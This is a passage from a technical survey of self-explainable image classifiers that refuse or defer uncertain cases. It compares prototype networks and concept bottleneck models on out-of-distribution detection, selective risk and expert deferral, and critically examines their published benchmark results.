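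p(f | c) = π₁ N(f; μ₁, S) + π₂ N(f; μ₂, S) + …

Each N is a Gaussian with centre μ and spread S, and the weights π add up to 1. The network computes a likelihood p(x | c) for each class from how well the patches of an image x fit that class's prototypes, then predicts the class with the highest likelihood. Prototypes with low weights contribute little, so users can remove them to shorten the explanations.

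Training combines gradient descent, which adjusts the feature extractor, with expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting mixtures, which adjusts the Gaussians. The loss for gradient descent includes the classification error and a term that makes the network use less prominent parts of the object as well as the best match. Expectation–maximisation first divides each training feature among the prototypes of its class. For example, if a class has two prototypes with equal mixture weights, and their densities at a feature are 0.06 and 0.02, they receive 75% and 25% of it. The method then moves each prototype's centre towards the average of the features, weighted by the prototype's share of each, and updates the mixture weights. An additional term discourages duplicate prototypes within a class.

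The quantity for refusal is the total likelihood,

p(x) = p(x | class 1) p(class 1) + p(x | class 2) p(class 2) + …,

which is low only if the image is improbable under every class. MGProto learns from known images alone, and the researchers set its cut-off by the usual FPR95 rule.

In MGProto, however, all prototypes share one fixed spread, S, so the same distance gives the same density around every centre. The model can account for a more varied class only by placing its prototypes farther apart. In the dog example, suppose every prototype has a standard deviation of 2, pugs have one prototype at 0, and mongrels have three equally weighted ones at 16, 20 and 24. The photograph at 24 then has a density of 0.076 under "mongrel", and the photograph at 4 has 0.027 under "pug". The mongrel photograph correctly gets the higher density, but the ratio is about 3, compared with about 450 for the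 true distributions.

Wang and colleagues tested MGProto on datasets of birds, cars, dogs and pets, and reported state-of-the-art detection of unrelated images. They compared its FPR95 with that of PIP-Net, which adds up prototype evidence without modelling its density. They also compared MGProto with the maximum softmax probability and other post-hoc scores on the same ResNet-18 backbone, with CIFAR-10 as the known dataset. The shared backbone makes this a fairer test of built-in abstention than the comparison with PIP-Net. But MGProto changes both the training and the score, so any difference could come from the features or from the Gaussians.

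Engineers can also fit Gaussians to the concepts of a network that is already trained. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) fits them to measurements of how much each concept contributed to an ordinary classifier's answers, and uses the resulting prototypes to identify unrelated images. Measuring likelihood under a prototype therefore doesn't by itself justify building a new architecture.

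When MGProto rejects an image, it still shows prototypes and their likelihoods, so a person can see that no known class explains the image well. Wang and colleagues left a user study to future work, so it is unknown whether this helps people decide what to do next.

### How a foreign input can have a high likelihood

Refusing improbable inputs screens out unrelated images only if the model assigns those images low probability. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known 2019 finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that density models can assign higher likelihoods to unrelated data than to their training data.

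This can happen with Gaussians in many dimensions, for example. Suppose a class has 100 independent Gaussian features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a typical member from the centre is about 100, because each feature contributes 1 on average. The density is e⁵⁰ times higher at the centre than at that distance, but members of the class almost never lie near the centre, because all 100 features would have to be close to 0. An unrelated image could have such features. It would be unlike any known image and still have a higher likelihood than all of them, so any lower limit on likelihood that rejected it would also reject every known image.

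Another cause is the feature extractor, which may map a foreign image to the same features as a known one. ProtoFlow rules this out because its network is invertible, so two different images never have the same features. But its likelihood for an image also depends on how much the network stretches the space around it. If a network multiplies each of 100 numbers by 1.1, it raises the density by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. This factor is the same for every class, so it cancels out of the class probabilities but stays in the total likelihood. A foreign image in a strongly stretched region can therefore receive a high likelihood.

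MGProto avoids part of the problem by measuring the density of learned features instead of pixels. Features trained to tell birds apart should depend less on properties such as overall smoothness. But the design does not prevent the features of an unrelated image from falling near a prototype's centre, so experiments are needed to test whether the network rejects such images.

### Prob-PSENN

Vadillo, Santana and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks*, went further and made each prototype a random variable. Their network, Prob-PSENN, has one Gaussian per class and learns its full covariance, meaning its spread in every direction. It classifies an image in four steps:

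1. An encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers, 40 in the largest version in the main experiments.
2. The network draws one random prototype from each class's Gaussian.
3. It measures the squared distance from the encoded image to each prototype and applies a softmax to the negative distances.
4. It repeats the draw many times and averages the class probabilities.

A decoder can turn any prototype into a picture. For example, different prototypes drawn for the digit 7 could produce sevens with and without a crossbar.

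The loss function is a weighted sum of three terms:

classification error + reconstruction error − log density of the encoded image under its class's Gaussian.

Training uses no unrelated images. The classification term of the loss averages over several draws of the prototypes, and the reconstruction term compares each image with the decoder's copy. The density term pulls the prototypes' Gaussians and the encoded training images together, so that randomly drawn prototypes resemble real examples. The network is also a variational autoencoder, so it encodes each image as a narrow Gaussian distribution instead of a point, and another term keeps these distributions close to a standard Gaussian.

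Prob-PSENN distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about its explanations. Aleatoric uncertainty, or ambiguity, is how much an image's distances to two classes overlap. If its distances to random fours are spread evenly between 10 and 20, and its distances to random nines between 15 and 25, the overlap is 0.5. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for separate ones.

Epistemic uncertainty corresponds to novelty here. The network takes an image's average distance to the nearest class and calculates the share of that class's training images that were at least as close. Vadillo and colleagues set a threshold on this share, such as 0.95 or 0.99.

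The learned covariance has almost no effect on this score. For a Gaussian with centre μ, the average squared distance from an encoded image e to a random prototype is

‖e − μ‖² + the sum of the variances.

The second part is the same for every image compared with that class, so it doesn't affect how the network ranks a new image against the class's training images. In the dog example, the photograph at 4 has an average squared distance of 16 + 1 = 17 from "pug", and more than 99.99% of pugs have a smaller one. The photograph at 24 has an average squared distance of 16 + 16 = 32 from "mongrel", and 68% of mongrels have a smaller one. The rule refuses the first and accepts the second, as it should. But a single-point prototype with the same ranking would make the same decisions, and Kaden and colleagues used nearly the same rule for virus sequences. The score also doesn't reflect the shape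 of the class. If mongrels had a standard deviation of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, a dog 4 units away would get the same score in either direction.

The term "epistemic" can also mislead here, because it usually refers to uncertainty that more data would remove. The spread of Prob-PSENN's prototypes represents the variety within a class, which would remain however many examples of that class the network was trained on. Vadillo and colleagues propose a Bayesian version as future work, which could give the measure a firmer basis.

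They tested the network on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing images and handwritten Japanese characters from K-MNIST. The table shows the effect of refusing every image with an epistemic uncertainty above 0.95.

| Collection | Accuracy without refusals | Share refused | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 6.8% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.0% | 17.5% | 97.3% |
| K-MNIST | 96.6% | 19.8% | 99.7% |

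The cut-off should reject about 5% of images like those in training, but it rejected up to four times as many. The test images must have been farther from the centres than the training images, so a cut-off set on training distances is too strict. Setting it on known images held out from training would correct this.

The refusals removed most of the errors, but about two thirds of the refused images would have been classified correctly. Out of 10,000 clothing images, the network would get about 800 wrong if it answered every case. With the cut-off, it refuses about 1,750 images, including roughly 580 of those 800. The published comparison doesn't include an ordinary confidence threshold that refuses the same 17.5%, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better or worse.

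Vadillo and colleagues trained Prob-PSENN on MNIST and tested it on images of clothing and Japanese characters. Nearly all of these images had very high epistemic uncertainty, while the values for new digits were spread evenly. They report the results as histograms, without an AUROC or a post-hoc baseline.

Digits and clothing are easy to separate. In *Improving Explainability of Softmax Classifiers Using a Prototype-Based Joint Embedding Method*, Sit, Keith and Bergen (2024) tested the same pair, and an ordinary network's softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.984. Their own network, PB&J, reached 0.992 with the same settings. The gap was larger with clothing as the known collection and digits as the foreign one, where PB&J reached 0.951 and an ordinary network of the same type reached 0.843. PB&J compares an image with randomly chosen training images, one from each class, and its novelty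 score is the distance to the nearest class average. Because its explanations show individual training images while the score uses class averages, the images don't directly explain a refusal.

Prob-PSENN can explain ambiguous inputs well. For one digit between a 4 and a 9, it displayed sampled fours and nines that resembled the digit about equally, so a person could see why the answer was uncertain. Its explanations of novel inputs are less useful. The network can show the nearest prototypes and their large distances, but Vadillo and colleagues describe explanations far from the prototypes as uninformative. The design also doesn't fully answer the objection about likelihood, because its distance rule accepts any unrelated image that the encoder places near a centre. A poor reconstruction from the decoder might reveal such an image, but the refusal rule does not use the reconstruction error.

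### The enclosing autoencoder

ProtoDistVAE, the network by Orglmeister and colleagues, accepts an image as known only if its encoding lies in the region where known images lie and the decoder can reconstruct the image accurately. An unrelated image whose encoding falls in that region should fail the second condition, because the decoder has only learned to reconstruct known things. Of the three designs, this one addresses the objection most directly.

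The network extends an earlier prototype autoencoder, ProtoVAE. It measures the distance d from the encoded image to the nearest prototype of each class and turns it into a raw class score,

−(d/α)^β,

followed by a softmax. Both α and β were 2 in the experiments, so the score is −d²/4. Its slope is only 0.05 at a distance of 0.1, but 2 at a distance of 4. Training therefore pulls distant images in strongly and leaves nearby ones almost free to move. ProtoVAE's similarity function has its steepest slope close to the prototype, which can squeeze different images into a single point and leave the decoder unable to tell them apart.

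The loss function has four terms:

classification error + divergence from the prototype's Gaussian + reconstruction error + overlap between prototypes.

The divergence term keeps each encoded image close to a Gaussian of standard deviation 1 around the nearest prototype of its class. This term is much of the reason each class stays within a bounded region, since the classification term depends only on the relative distances to different classes. The reconstruction term uses LPIPS, which compares images through the features of a pretrained network and matches human judgement better than comparing pixels does. The last term keeps prototypes of the same class apart, but it had no effect in these experiments because each class had only one prototype. All the Gaussians have the same spread, so ProtoDistVAE, like MGProto, does not learn that mongrels vary more than pugs.

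The refusal score combines the reconstruction error with a distance ratio, which is the distance to the predicted class's prototype divided by the sum of the distances to all prototypes. The network rescales each so that chosen lower and upper percentiles of known validation images become 0 and 1, then uses the larger value as the score. Suppose the percentiles are 0.10 and 0.30 for the ratio, and 0.20 and 0.40 for the reconstruction error. An image with a ratio of 0.15 and an error of 0.60 gets rescaled values of 0.25 and 2.0. Its final score is 2.0 because the decoder reconstructs it poorly, even though its distance ratio is within the usual range for known images.

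Training uses no unrelated images, although the network inside LPIPS may have been pretrained on similar ones. Orglmeister and colleagues report AUROC without setting a cut-off, so a user would have to choose one.

ProtoDistVAE was tested on OpenOOD, a public benchmark that pairs known image collections with unfamiliar ones that are either similar ("near") or dissimilar ("far"). The table compares its AUROC with that of two post-hoc scores for ordinary classifiers: the largest raw class score and the distance to the nearest training examples in feature space. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

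| Known images | Foreign images | ProtoDistVAE | Largest raw score | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Near | 0.999 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| MNIST | Far | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.800 | 0.861 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.906 | 0.888 | 0.928 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.653 | 0.810 | 0.799 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.742 | 0.786 | 0.822 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.696 | 0.736 | 0.808 |
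| ImageNet | Far | 0.801 | 0.923 | 0.980 |
| 6 MNIST classes | Other MNIST classes | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.975 |
| 20 TinyImageNet classes | Other TinyImageNet classes | 0.624 | 0.755 | 0.741 |

ProtoDistVAE did best on handwritten digits and worse than nearest neighbours in every other row. The results for the post-hoc scores come from the benchmark's publication, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture on a single trained backbone. Still, the differences on varied images are large. ProtoDistVAE was also much less accurate on known images, classifying 48.8% of them correctly on CIFAR-100, against 77.1% for the ordinary classifier. Orglmeister and colleagues suggest that when there are many varied classes, estimating the known region and separating the classes in the same feature space interfere with each other.

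Reconstruction, rather than the prototypes alone, probably accounts for much of the success on digits. In an earlier comparison with ProtoVAE, ProtoDistVAE used only its softmax probability, which depends on the distances to the prototypes. With encodings of the same size, it scored 0.914 on near images and 0.934 on far ones, below ProtoVAE's 0.923 and 0.991. The combined score in the table reached 0.999 and 1.000, but that network was trained with a different set-up, so the difference doesn't measure the contribution of reconstruction exactly. An engineer could get a similar check by adding a separate autoencoder to an ordinary classifier.

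### The railway test

The network's designers also tested it on images from the kind of system they work on. A camera on a commuter train recorded ordinary journeys, and a program proposed regions that might contain people or trains. After checking the labels by hand, the designers had 8,351 images of people, 8,340 of trains and 5,001 false detections, which contained neither. They trained the network on 60% of the images of people and trains, and used the false detections only for testing.

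The AUROC was 0.879 with the same combination of scores as before, and 0.888 when the network's softmax probability replaced the distance ratio. When a false detection was paired with a real person or train, the network rated the false detection as more familiar about one time in nine. The false detections are a harder and more realistic test than clothing shown to a digit classifier, because a detection program had already mistaken them for objects of interest.

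The baselines included post-hoc thresholds, such as one on the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. Orglmeister and colleagues name ProtoDistVAE and PixMix as the best methods on these images. PixMix trains an ordinary classifier on photographs mixed with fractal patterns and has no prototypes, so improving on a plain threshold did not require a self-explainable network. The dataset is not public, so others cannot repeat the test.

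The researchers attribute the good result to the uniformity of the data. The images always show people and trains from similar angles, and lighting and weather vary little, so the network can learn nearly all the ways a known image might look. The design could help an engineer monitoring one fixed camera, but probably not someone classifying photographs from the internet.

ProtoDistVAE also helps people understand why it refused an image. It shows the decoder's reconstruction beside the original, and the differences indicate what the network failed to recognise. On the railway images, the decoder tended to redraw stations and other regular structures as trains, and background scenery as people. A railway engineer could infer that the network treats straight parallel lines as evidence of a train, and collect more pictures of platforms.

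This works less well for varied collections. The decoded prototypes were clear for digits and railway images but much less expressive for CIFAR-10. *ProtoGMVAE* (Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues, 2026) found that the prototypes of the older ProtoVAE bunch together. When ProtoVAE was trained with 20 prototypes to separate odd digits from even ones, most decoded prototypes were abstract shapes, and a few prototypes attracted nearly all the images. ProtoGMVAE learns a Gaussian mixture that covers the data more evenly, and its prototypes included every digit. It was less accurate on CIFAR-10, at 82.0% against 84.6%, and was not tested on unrelated images. ProtoDistVAE changes the parts of ProtoVAE that encourage bunching, but with one prototype per class it can show only one typical person and one typical train.

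## Experiments on concept-based networks that answer only some cases

Concept-based networks can explain a refusal in words, such as "cannot tell whether the wing is red", whereas prototype networks offer a picture or a distance. In many experiments on concept-based networks, a person then supplies some of the answers the network withholds. Either the network's refusals or the person's knowledge can improve the results, and the published figures often combine the two effects.

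### The bottleneck and its uncertain concepts

The standard concept network is the concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its detector predicts a probability for each concept, and its head computes the class from the concepts alone.

Suppose a network recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, from three concepts. Its head gives melanoma a probability of 95% if at least two of the concepts are present and 5% otherwise. For both lesions in the table, the detector can't determine whether irregular dots are present.

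| | Lesion 1 | Lesion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of irregular blood vessels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probability of a blue-white veil | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Probability of irregular dots | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Melanoma, if the dots are present | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Melanoma, if the dots are absent | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Melanoma, averaged over both | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The presence of dots hardly affects the diagnosis for lesion 1, which almost certainly has two concepts already, but it determines the diagnosis for lesion 2. A network that abstained whenever a concept was uncertain would abstain on both lesions, while one that rounded every concept to yes or no would answer both and give lesion 2 a melanoma probability of 95% or 5%, even though the evidence is evenly balanced.

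Concept probabilities are useful for abstention only if they measure what their names suggest, which depends on the training. In independent training, the detector learns from concept labels and the head learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, the head learns from the finished detector's outputs. In joint training, both parts learn together, and the concept scores can carry other information about the class, a problem called leakage. *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso, 2022) cites a network that had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a three" and "is a four". The network did much better than chance even though its training data contained no threes or fours. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) looks for leakage by swapping parts between trained models. If accuracy falls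 sharply after a swap, the detector and the head had probably adapted to an encoding that other models don't share.

### Withholding the explanation but not the answer

Lockhart and colleagues designed the Sidecar model for collections in which many images lack concept labels. Its detector has a side output that predicts the class directly from the image. The detector learns to predict the concepts and the class jointly, while the head learns separately from the true concepts. If the highest concept probability exceeds 0.75, the head computes the class from the concepts. Otherwise the network discards all the concepts and returns the class from the side output, without an explanation.

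The switch therefore keeps or drops the whole list of concepts, not individual ones. The user always receives a class, so coverage in the usual sense is 100%.

The tests used digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. For each dataset, the original classes served as concepts for a broader classification, such as living things versus objects in CIFAR-10. Lockhart and colleagues removed concept labels at random from the training data and compared the Sidecar model with an ordinary bottleneck. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

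| Concept labels removed | Accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | Accuracy, Sidecar | Images the Sidecar explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6% | 96.4% | 65.3% |
| 25% | 87.6% | 95.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.3% | 95.6% | 11.0% |
| 75% | 50.4% | 95.5% | 0.5% |

An ordinary network without concepts reached 95.4% accuracy. The Sidecar model in the last row explained only one image in 200, so it is in effect that ordinary network. Its stable accuracy comes from the side channel and isn't evidence that abstention made the concepts more useful for classification.

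Withholding some explanations improved those that remained. With all labels present, their F1 score, which accounts for both missed and falsely reported concepts, was 0.91, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary bottleneck. But the ordinary bottleneck explained every image, so some of the difference must come from leaving out the hard images.

The switch suits these collections because each image has exactly one true concept. An image of a bird has dozens, and a single obvious one would let it pass however uncertain the rest were. Both lesions in the melanoma example would pass, since each has a concept at 0.99. *ReCAP* (2026) describes a finer rule that sets a separate uncertainty limit for each concept and withholds only the predictions that exceed it. This reduced concept errors on all five medical collections tested, for example from 23.3% to 9.6% on BrEaST and from 8.2% to 2.7% on WBCatt.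 The share of predictions kept varied between collections. Lower error among the remaining concepts doesn't show that the final diagnosis is safe, because the diagnosis may depend on a withheld concept.

### Passing concept uncertainty to the decision

Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, deal with that problem by computing the average in the last row of the melanoma table. Their conceptual safeguard considers every combination of present and absent concepts:

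probability of the class = sum over combinations of (probability of the combination × probability of the class given that combination).

The calculation assumes that the concepts are independent given the image, and that the image affects the class only through the concepts. The number of concept combinations grows from eight for three concepts to about 5 × 10³³ for 112, so for long lists the safeguard can average over a random sample of them.

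Engineers train the detector and the head, a logistic regression, separately and with no term for abstention. They then calibrate both so that, for example, about 80% of cases given a probability of 80% turn out positive. For a task with two classes, the safeguard answers only if one class has a probability above 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, it would answer for lesion 1 and abstain on lesion 2. Joren and colleagues prove that the selective risk is at most τ if the final probability is calibrated. They describe the method, which applies a threshold to confidence derived from named concepts, as post-hoc.

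The names let a person help without taking over the whole decision. Someone who can't identify a bird species may still be able to confirm that its wing is red. For each refused case, an algorithm estimates how much each confirmation would change the outcome:

gain = q × (1 − q) × (class probability if present − class probability if absent)².

Here q is the probability of the concept. The dots have a gain of about 0.19 for lesion 2 and less than 0.0001 for lesion 1, so an expert with limited time would look at lesion 2.

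Joren and colleagues tested the safeguard on two tasks with photographs of skin lesions, two with photographs of birds, and two with synthetic data in which they added noise to the concepts. The table shows coverage at τ = 0.1, a setting meant to keep selective risk at or below 10%. The last two columns include human help, with a confirmation budget of 20%.

| Task | No concepts | Bottleneck | Safeguard | Bottleneck, random concepts confirmed | Safeguard, selected concepts confirmed |
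|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warblers | 100% | 74.0% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Flycatchers | 82.7% | 44.2% | 36.5% | 46.2% | 100% |
| Melanoma | 0% | 0% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 72.9% |
| Skin cancer | 0% | 0% | 36.6% | 15.9% | 39.0% |
| Synthetic, noise 25% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 33.9% | 44.7% |
| Synthetic, noise 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.2% |

Without human help, averaging over the concepts increased coverage on three tasks, reduced it on one and made no difference on the synthetic data. The network without concepts answered more of the bird images than the safeguard did, but fewer of the skin lesion images. The skin lesion result reversed at τ = 0.2, where the network without concepts answered 86.6% of the images and the safeguard still answered only 36.6%.

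Human help made the larger difference, raising coverage from 14.3% to 72.9% on melanoma and from 36.5% to 100% on flycatchers, but the helper was simulated and always gave the correct concept. Joren and colleagues also attribute flycatcher coverage of 63.5% at the stricter τ of 0.05 to uncertainty averaging, but this figure includes randomly chosen confirmations. Without those confirmations, the safeguard answered none of the flycatcher images at that τ, while the plain bottleneck answered 26.9%.

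Judging from the percentages, the test sets probably had only about 70 melanoma images and 52 flycatcher images, so the safeguard's 14.3% on melanoma would be ten images. Some results are also the opposite of what one would expect. For example, raising the confirmation budget from 20% to 50% reduced warbler coverage from 100% to 92.7%.

*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) keeps the confirmation step but measures uncertainty by how much similarly accurate networks disagree. In a test on photographs of beavers, this increased coverage and selective accuracy and required fewer confirmed concepts.

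### Deferring to an expert who can be wrong

Real experts make mistakes, and a network that can't anticipate them may ask for help that makes its answer worse. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, include the expert's mistakes in the training. Every concept has its own predictor with an additional output, "defer", and so does the final class. The ideal penalty for each prediction is:

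- 1 for a wrong answer from the network and 0 for a right one;
- λ for deferring, plus 1 if the expert is wrong.

Suppose the network has a 30% chance of misjudging the shape of a bird's bill and the expert has a 10% chance. The expected penalty is then 0.3 for answering and 0.1 + λ for deferring. With λ = 0.1, deferring has the lower penalty (0.2), so the network should defer. With λ = 0.25, the penalty for deferring rises to 0.35, so the network should answer. If the expert never erred, this would be Chow's rule, with λ as the penalty for refusing to answer.

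Gradient descent can't work directly with a count of errors, so training minimises a smooth substitute:

−log p(correct answer) − (1 − λ) × [expert right] × log p(defer) − λ × [expert wrong] × sum of log p(each possible answer).

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true for that training example and 0 otherwise. The middle term rewards deferring when the expert was right, and the last term pushes probability back towards the network's own answers when the expert was wrong. Pugnana and colleagues prove that minimising this loss also minimises the ideal loss, provided that the predictors share no trained parameters. Unlike the safeguard's refusals, these deferrals are abstention by construction. The network learns them separately for each concept, which requires examples of the expert's answers.

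The experiments used synthetic data, 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and a collection of bird images with 112 concepts. The CIFAR-10 images had class labels from real people, but their concept answers came from a simulated expert who was always right. For the birds, the concept answers were fallible and the class answers were perfect. The baselines included an ordinary concept bottleneck and an opaque network that could defer the class prediction.

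These experiments measure the combined accuracy of the network and the expert. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results with λ = 0, meaning there is no penalty for deferring.

| Design | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|
| Can defer concepts and class | 98.4% |
| Can defer only the class | 91.9% |
| Can defer only concepts | 90.7% |
| Opaque network, can defer the class | 94.7% |

The full design predicted the class itself for 81.6% of images. Errors affected 1.6% of all images, so the network's selective risk was at most 1.6/81.6, or 2.0%. This low risk can't be attributed to abstention alone, because the network could base its class predictions on concepts supplied by the perfect expert. With λ at 0.5, accuracy fell to 82.9%, below the opaque network's 87.8%.

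Deferring the class helped on CIFAR-10 because the 16 concepts don't separate deer from cats, even when every concept is answered correctly. On the birds, where the expert's concept answers could be wrong, deferring concepts brought no clear gain over deferring only the class. The network supplied the species for 74.6% of birds at λ = 0.10 and 88.9% at λ = 0.50. At λ = 0.05 or below, accuracy was close to 100% only because the expert named nearly every bird.

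On the synthetic data, the deferring bottleneck answered 83% of cases itself at λ = 0.15, compared with 55% for the opaque network that could defer. Their accuracy was similar. This doesn't show that the bottleneck needed less human work, because it could also send concepts to the expert.

The design worked well on one photograph of a sparrow. The network deferred five of the 112 concepts to the expert, including the colours of the underparts, which were hidden by grass, and of the back, which was out of view. With the expert's answers, some of which were wrong, the network named the right species, which it had failed to do on its own.

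### Distance to a list of expected concepts

In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) give each class one prototype, a list of ones and zeros that marks which concepts should be present. The distance from an image to a class is the sum of the differences between the image's concept scores and the class's prototype.

If the melanoma prototype is (1, 1, 1) and the benign one is (0, 0, 0), lesion 1 is 0.52 from melanoma and 2.48 from benign, and lesion 2 is 1.50 from both. The network returns every class whose prototype is within a fixed distance of the lesion. With a limit of 1, it would label lesion 1 as melanoma and return an empty set, a refusal, for lesion 2. With a limit of 2, it would return both labels for lesion 2. A strict limit can therefore make an ambiguous case look like a novel one.

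An uncertain concept with a score of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the distance from every class, even if it doesn't matter for the decision. Several uncertain but irrelevant concepts can therefore push a clear case over the limit. The averaging in a conceptual safeguard would avoid this.

Zhang and colleagues train the detector first and then fit the prototypes by minimising

distance to the correct prototype − average distance to the others + penalty for long lists + penalty for values between 0 and 1.

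This loss has no term for abstention. The limit is set after training, using conformal prediction on held-out images, and is meant to keep the correct class among the returned labels 95% of the time. The baseline is a logistic regression on the same concept scores, with its own conformal limit on the class probabilities. In both collections below, each method returned at most one label per image on average, so the results convert directly into coverage and selective risk.

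| Collection | Coverage, logistic regression | Selective risk | Coverage, prototypes | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 70.5% | 7.9% | 46.7% | 5.0% |
| RIVAL10, ten everyday classes | 94.9% | 0.04% | 94.6% | 0.08% |

On the bird dataset, the prototype method had a lower selective risk than the logistic regression but a much lower coverage. It classified 44% of all birds correctly, compared with 65% for the logistic regression, which might have matched its risk if it had abstained as often. On RIVAL10, where coverage was nearly equal, the logistic regression made about half as many errors, though both methods made very few. On a third dataset, of skin lesions, neither method abstained, and the prototype method returned an average of 3.4 of the five possible diagnoses.

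Those bird figures also show that the conformal limit failed. The returned set should have contained the correct species for 95% of birds, but it did so for only 44% or 65%. The calibration images can't have been representative of the test images, and Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy was much lower on the bird test set than in training.

### Several labels, or one test fewer

*Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents unSENN, which responds to uncertainty by returning a set of possible labels instead of refusing to answer. It first uses held-out images to measure how far the predicted concepts usually lie from the true ones. For a new image, it searches all concept scores within that distance of the prediction and keeps every label that the head gives to any of them. For lesion 1, changing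 the dots score from 0.5 to 0 or 1 leaves the diagnosis the same, so the set would contain only melanoma. For lesion 2, the diagnosis depends on whether the score becomes 0 or 1, so the set would contain both diagnoses.

The set always includes the network's own prediction, so it is never empty, and even an image unlike anything in training gets a label. Qian and colleagues tested unSENN on digits and on CIFAR-100, where 100 fine classes served as concepts for 20 broad ones. On CIFAR-100, with a promised coverage (how often the set contains the true label) of 90%, unSENN returned a single correct label for 84.7% of images, against 80.5% for ordinary conformal prediction on the class probabilities.

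The coverage guarantee seems to have failed. The sets contained 1.03 labels on average and none could be empty, so at most about 3% had more than one. The true label was therefore in the set for no more than about 88% of images. One possible cause is the head, since the right concepts ensure the right label only if the head maps them to labels correctly.

*What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (Bahng, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) presents networks that always return one species but are designed to reduce requests for genetic data, which can require capturing or killing an insect. The main network combines scores from image prototypes and genetic prototypes. Before requesting genetic data, it predicts the genetic scores from the photograph, with a conformal margin of error. It skips the genetic test if the leading species would stay ahead even with the least favourable scores within that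 margin.

On 516 insect species, this network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each species) of 97.3% while classifying 40.3% of specimens from images alone. A prototype network that used only images reached 79.1%, and one that used only genetic data reached 98.2%. A second design, a decision tree that checks one image or genetic prototype at each step, used images alone for 76.2% of specimens but reached 82.6%. The first network is in effect an image classifier that abstains on about 60% of cases and sends them to a more accurate test, so its accuracy depends partly on the genetic data, just as a deferring network's accuracy depends partly on the expert's knowledge.

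### New classes made of familiar concepts

The experiments with these six designs used only test cases from known classes. A new class can be especially hard for a concept bottleneck to detect, because the head receives only the list of concepts.

Suppose a network has the concepts "red wing", "hooked beak" and "webbed feet", and a known species has the first two. An unseen species also has a red wing and a hooked beak, and differs only in a white band on its tail. The detector correctly outputs 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02. No concept is uncertain, so a safeguard that relies on concept uncertainty would not detect the new species, and the outputs are only 0.07 from the known species' prototype. If a person were asked to confirm the concepts, their correct answers would increase the network's confidence in the wrong species.

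If the new species had an unusual combination of features, such as a red wing with webbed feet, a distance rule could detect it. But distance can fail even for an image that contains no bird. Suppose an ordinary bird's 312 concept scores are each off by 0.05 on average, which puts the bird about 15.6 from its prototype. If the detector finds no concepts in a photograph of a lorry, the photograph is only 12 from a species whose prototype lists 12 concepts. The penalty for long lists makes the prototypes easier to read but also makes this mistake more likely.

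Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, tested a bottleneck on unseen classes. They repeatedly held out a fifth of the classes from the training of both the detector and the head. Their head, FERL, is a tree of rules such as "if the wing is red and the beak is hooked, then species A". A rule can apply partially, and the remainder counts as ignorance. If the only relevant rule applies with a strength of 0.3, ignorance is 0.7. FERL returns the best-supported class and every class whose support is lower by no more than the ignorance. It abstains if that includes all the classes.

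This abstention follows from the architecture, but it doesn't detect new classes that resemble known ones. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez withheld classes from tables of ordinary measurements, the rules still applied to the new cases, so ignorance didn't distinguish them from known ones. FERL therefore stores, for each rule, the typical values of the concepts that the rule doesn't check, and uses an additional score to measure how unusual a new image's values are. In the example, it might detect that a bird with a red wing and a hooked beak has unusual feet.

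The table compares this score with three standard detectors that received the same concept probabilities. The refusal rates use thresholds chosen on known classes.

| Score | AUROC, birds | Unseen birds refused | AUROC, animals | Unseen animals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERL | 0.682 | 10.2% | 0.862 | 57.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.705 | 13.6% | 0.882 | 53.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.702 | 13.5% | 0.880 | 56.2% |
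| Isolation forest | 0.588 | 8.5% | 0.818 | 39.1% |

Every method accepted more than 85% of the images of unseen bird species as known. The AUROC values for FERL and the two distance methods are close to the 0.691 that Sinhamahapatra and colleagues measured for ProtoPNet on unseen species from the same bird collection, though the two studies withheld different species. Unseen animals were easier to detect, probably because a new kind of animal differs from the known ones in more of the listed attributes than a new bird species does.

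Building the score into the head brought no clear advantage. A nearest-neighbour detector, which can be added to any finished bottleneck, had a higher AUROC than FERL on both collections. FERL refused slightly more unseen animals, but that lead depends on the threshold, since its FPR95 was 75.8%, against 54.3% for nearest neighbours. All four methods worked from the concepts, so the comparison doesn't show how many more unseen birds a detector with access to the image features might have caught.

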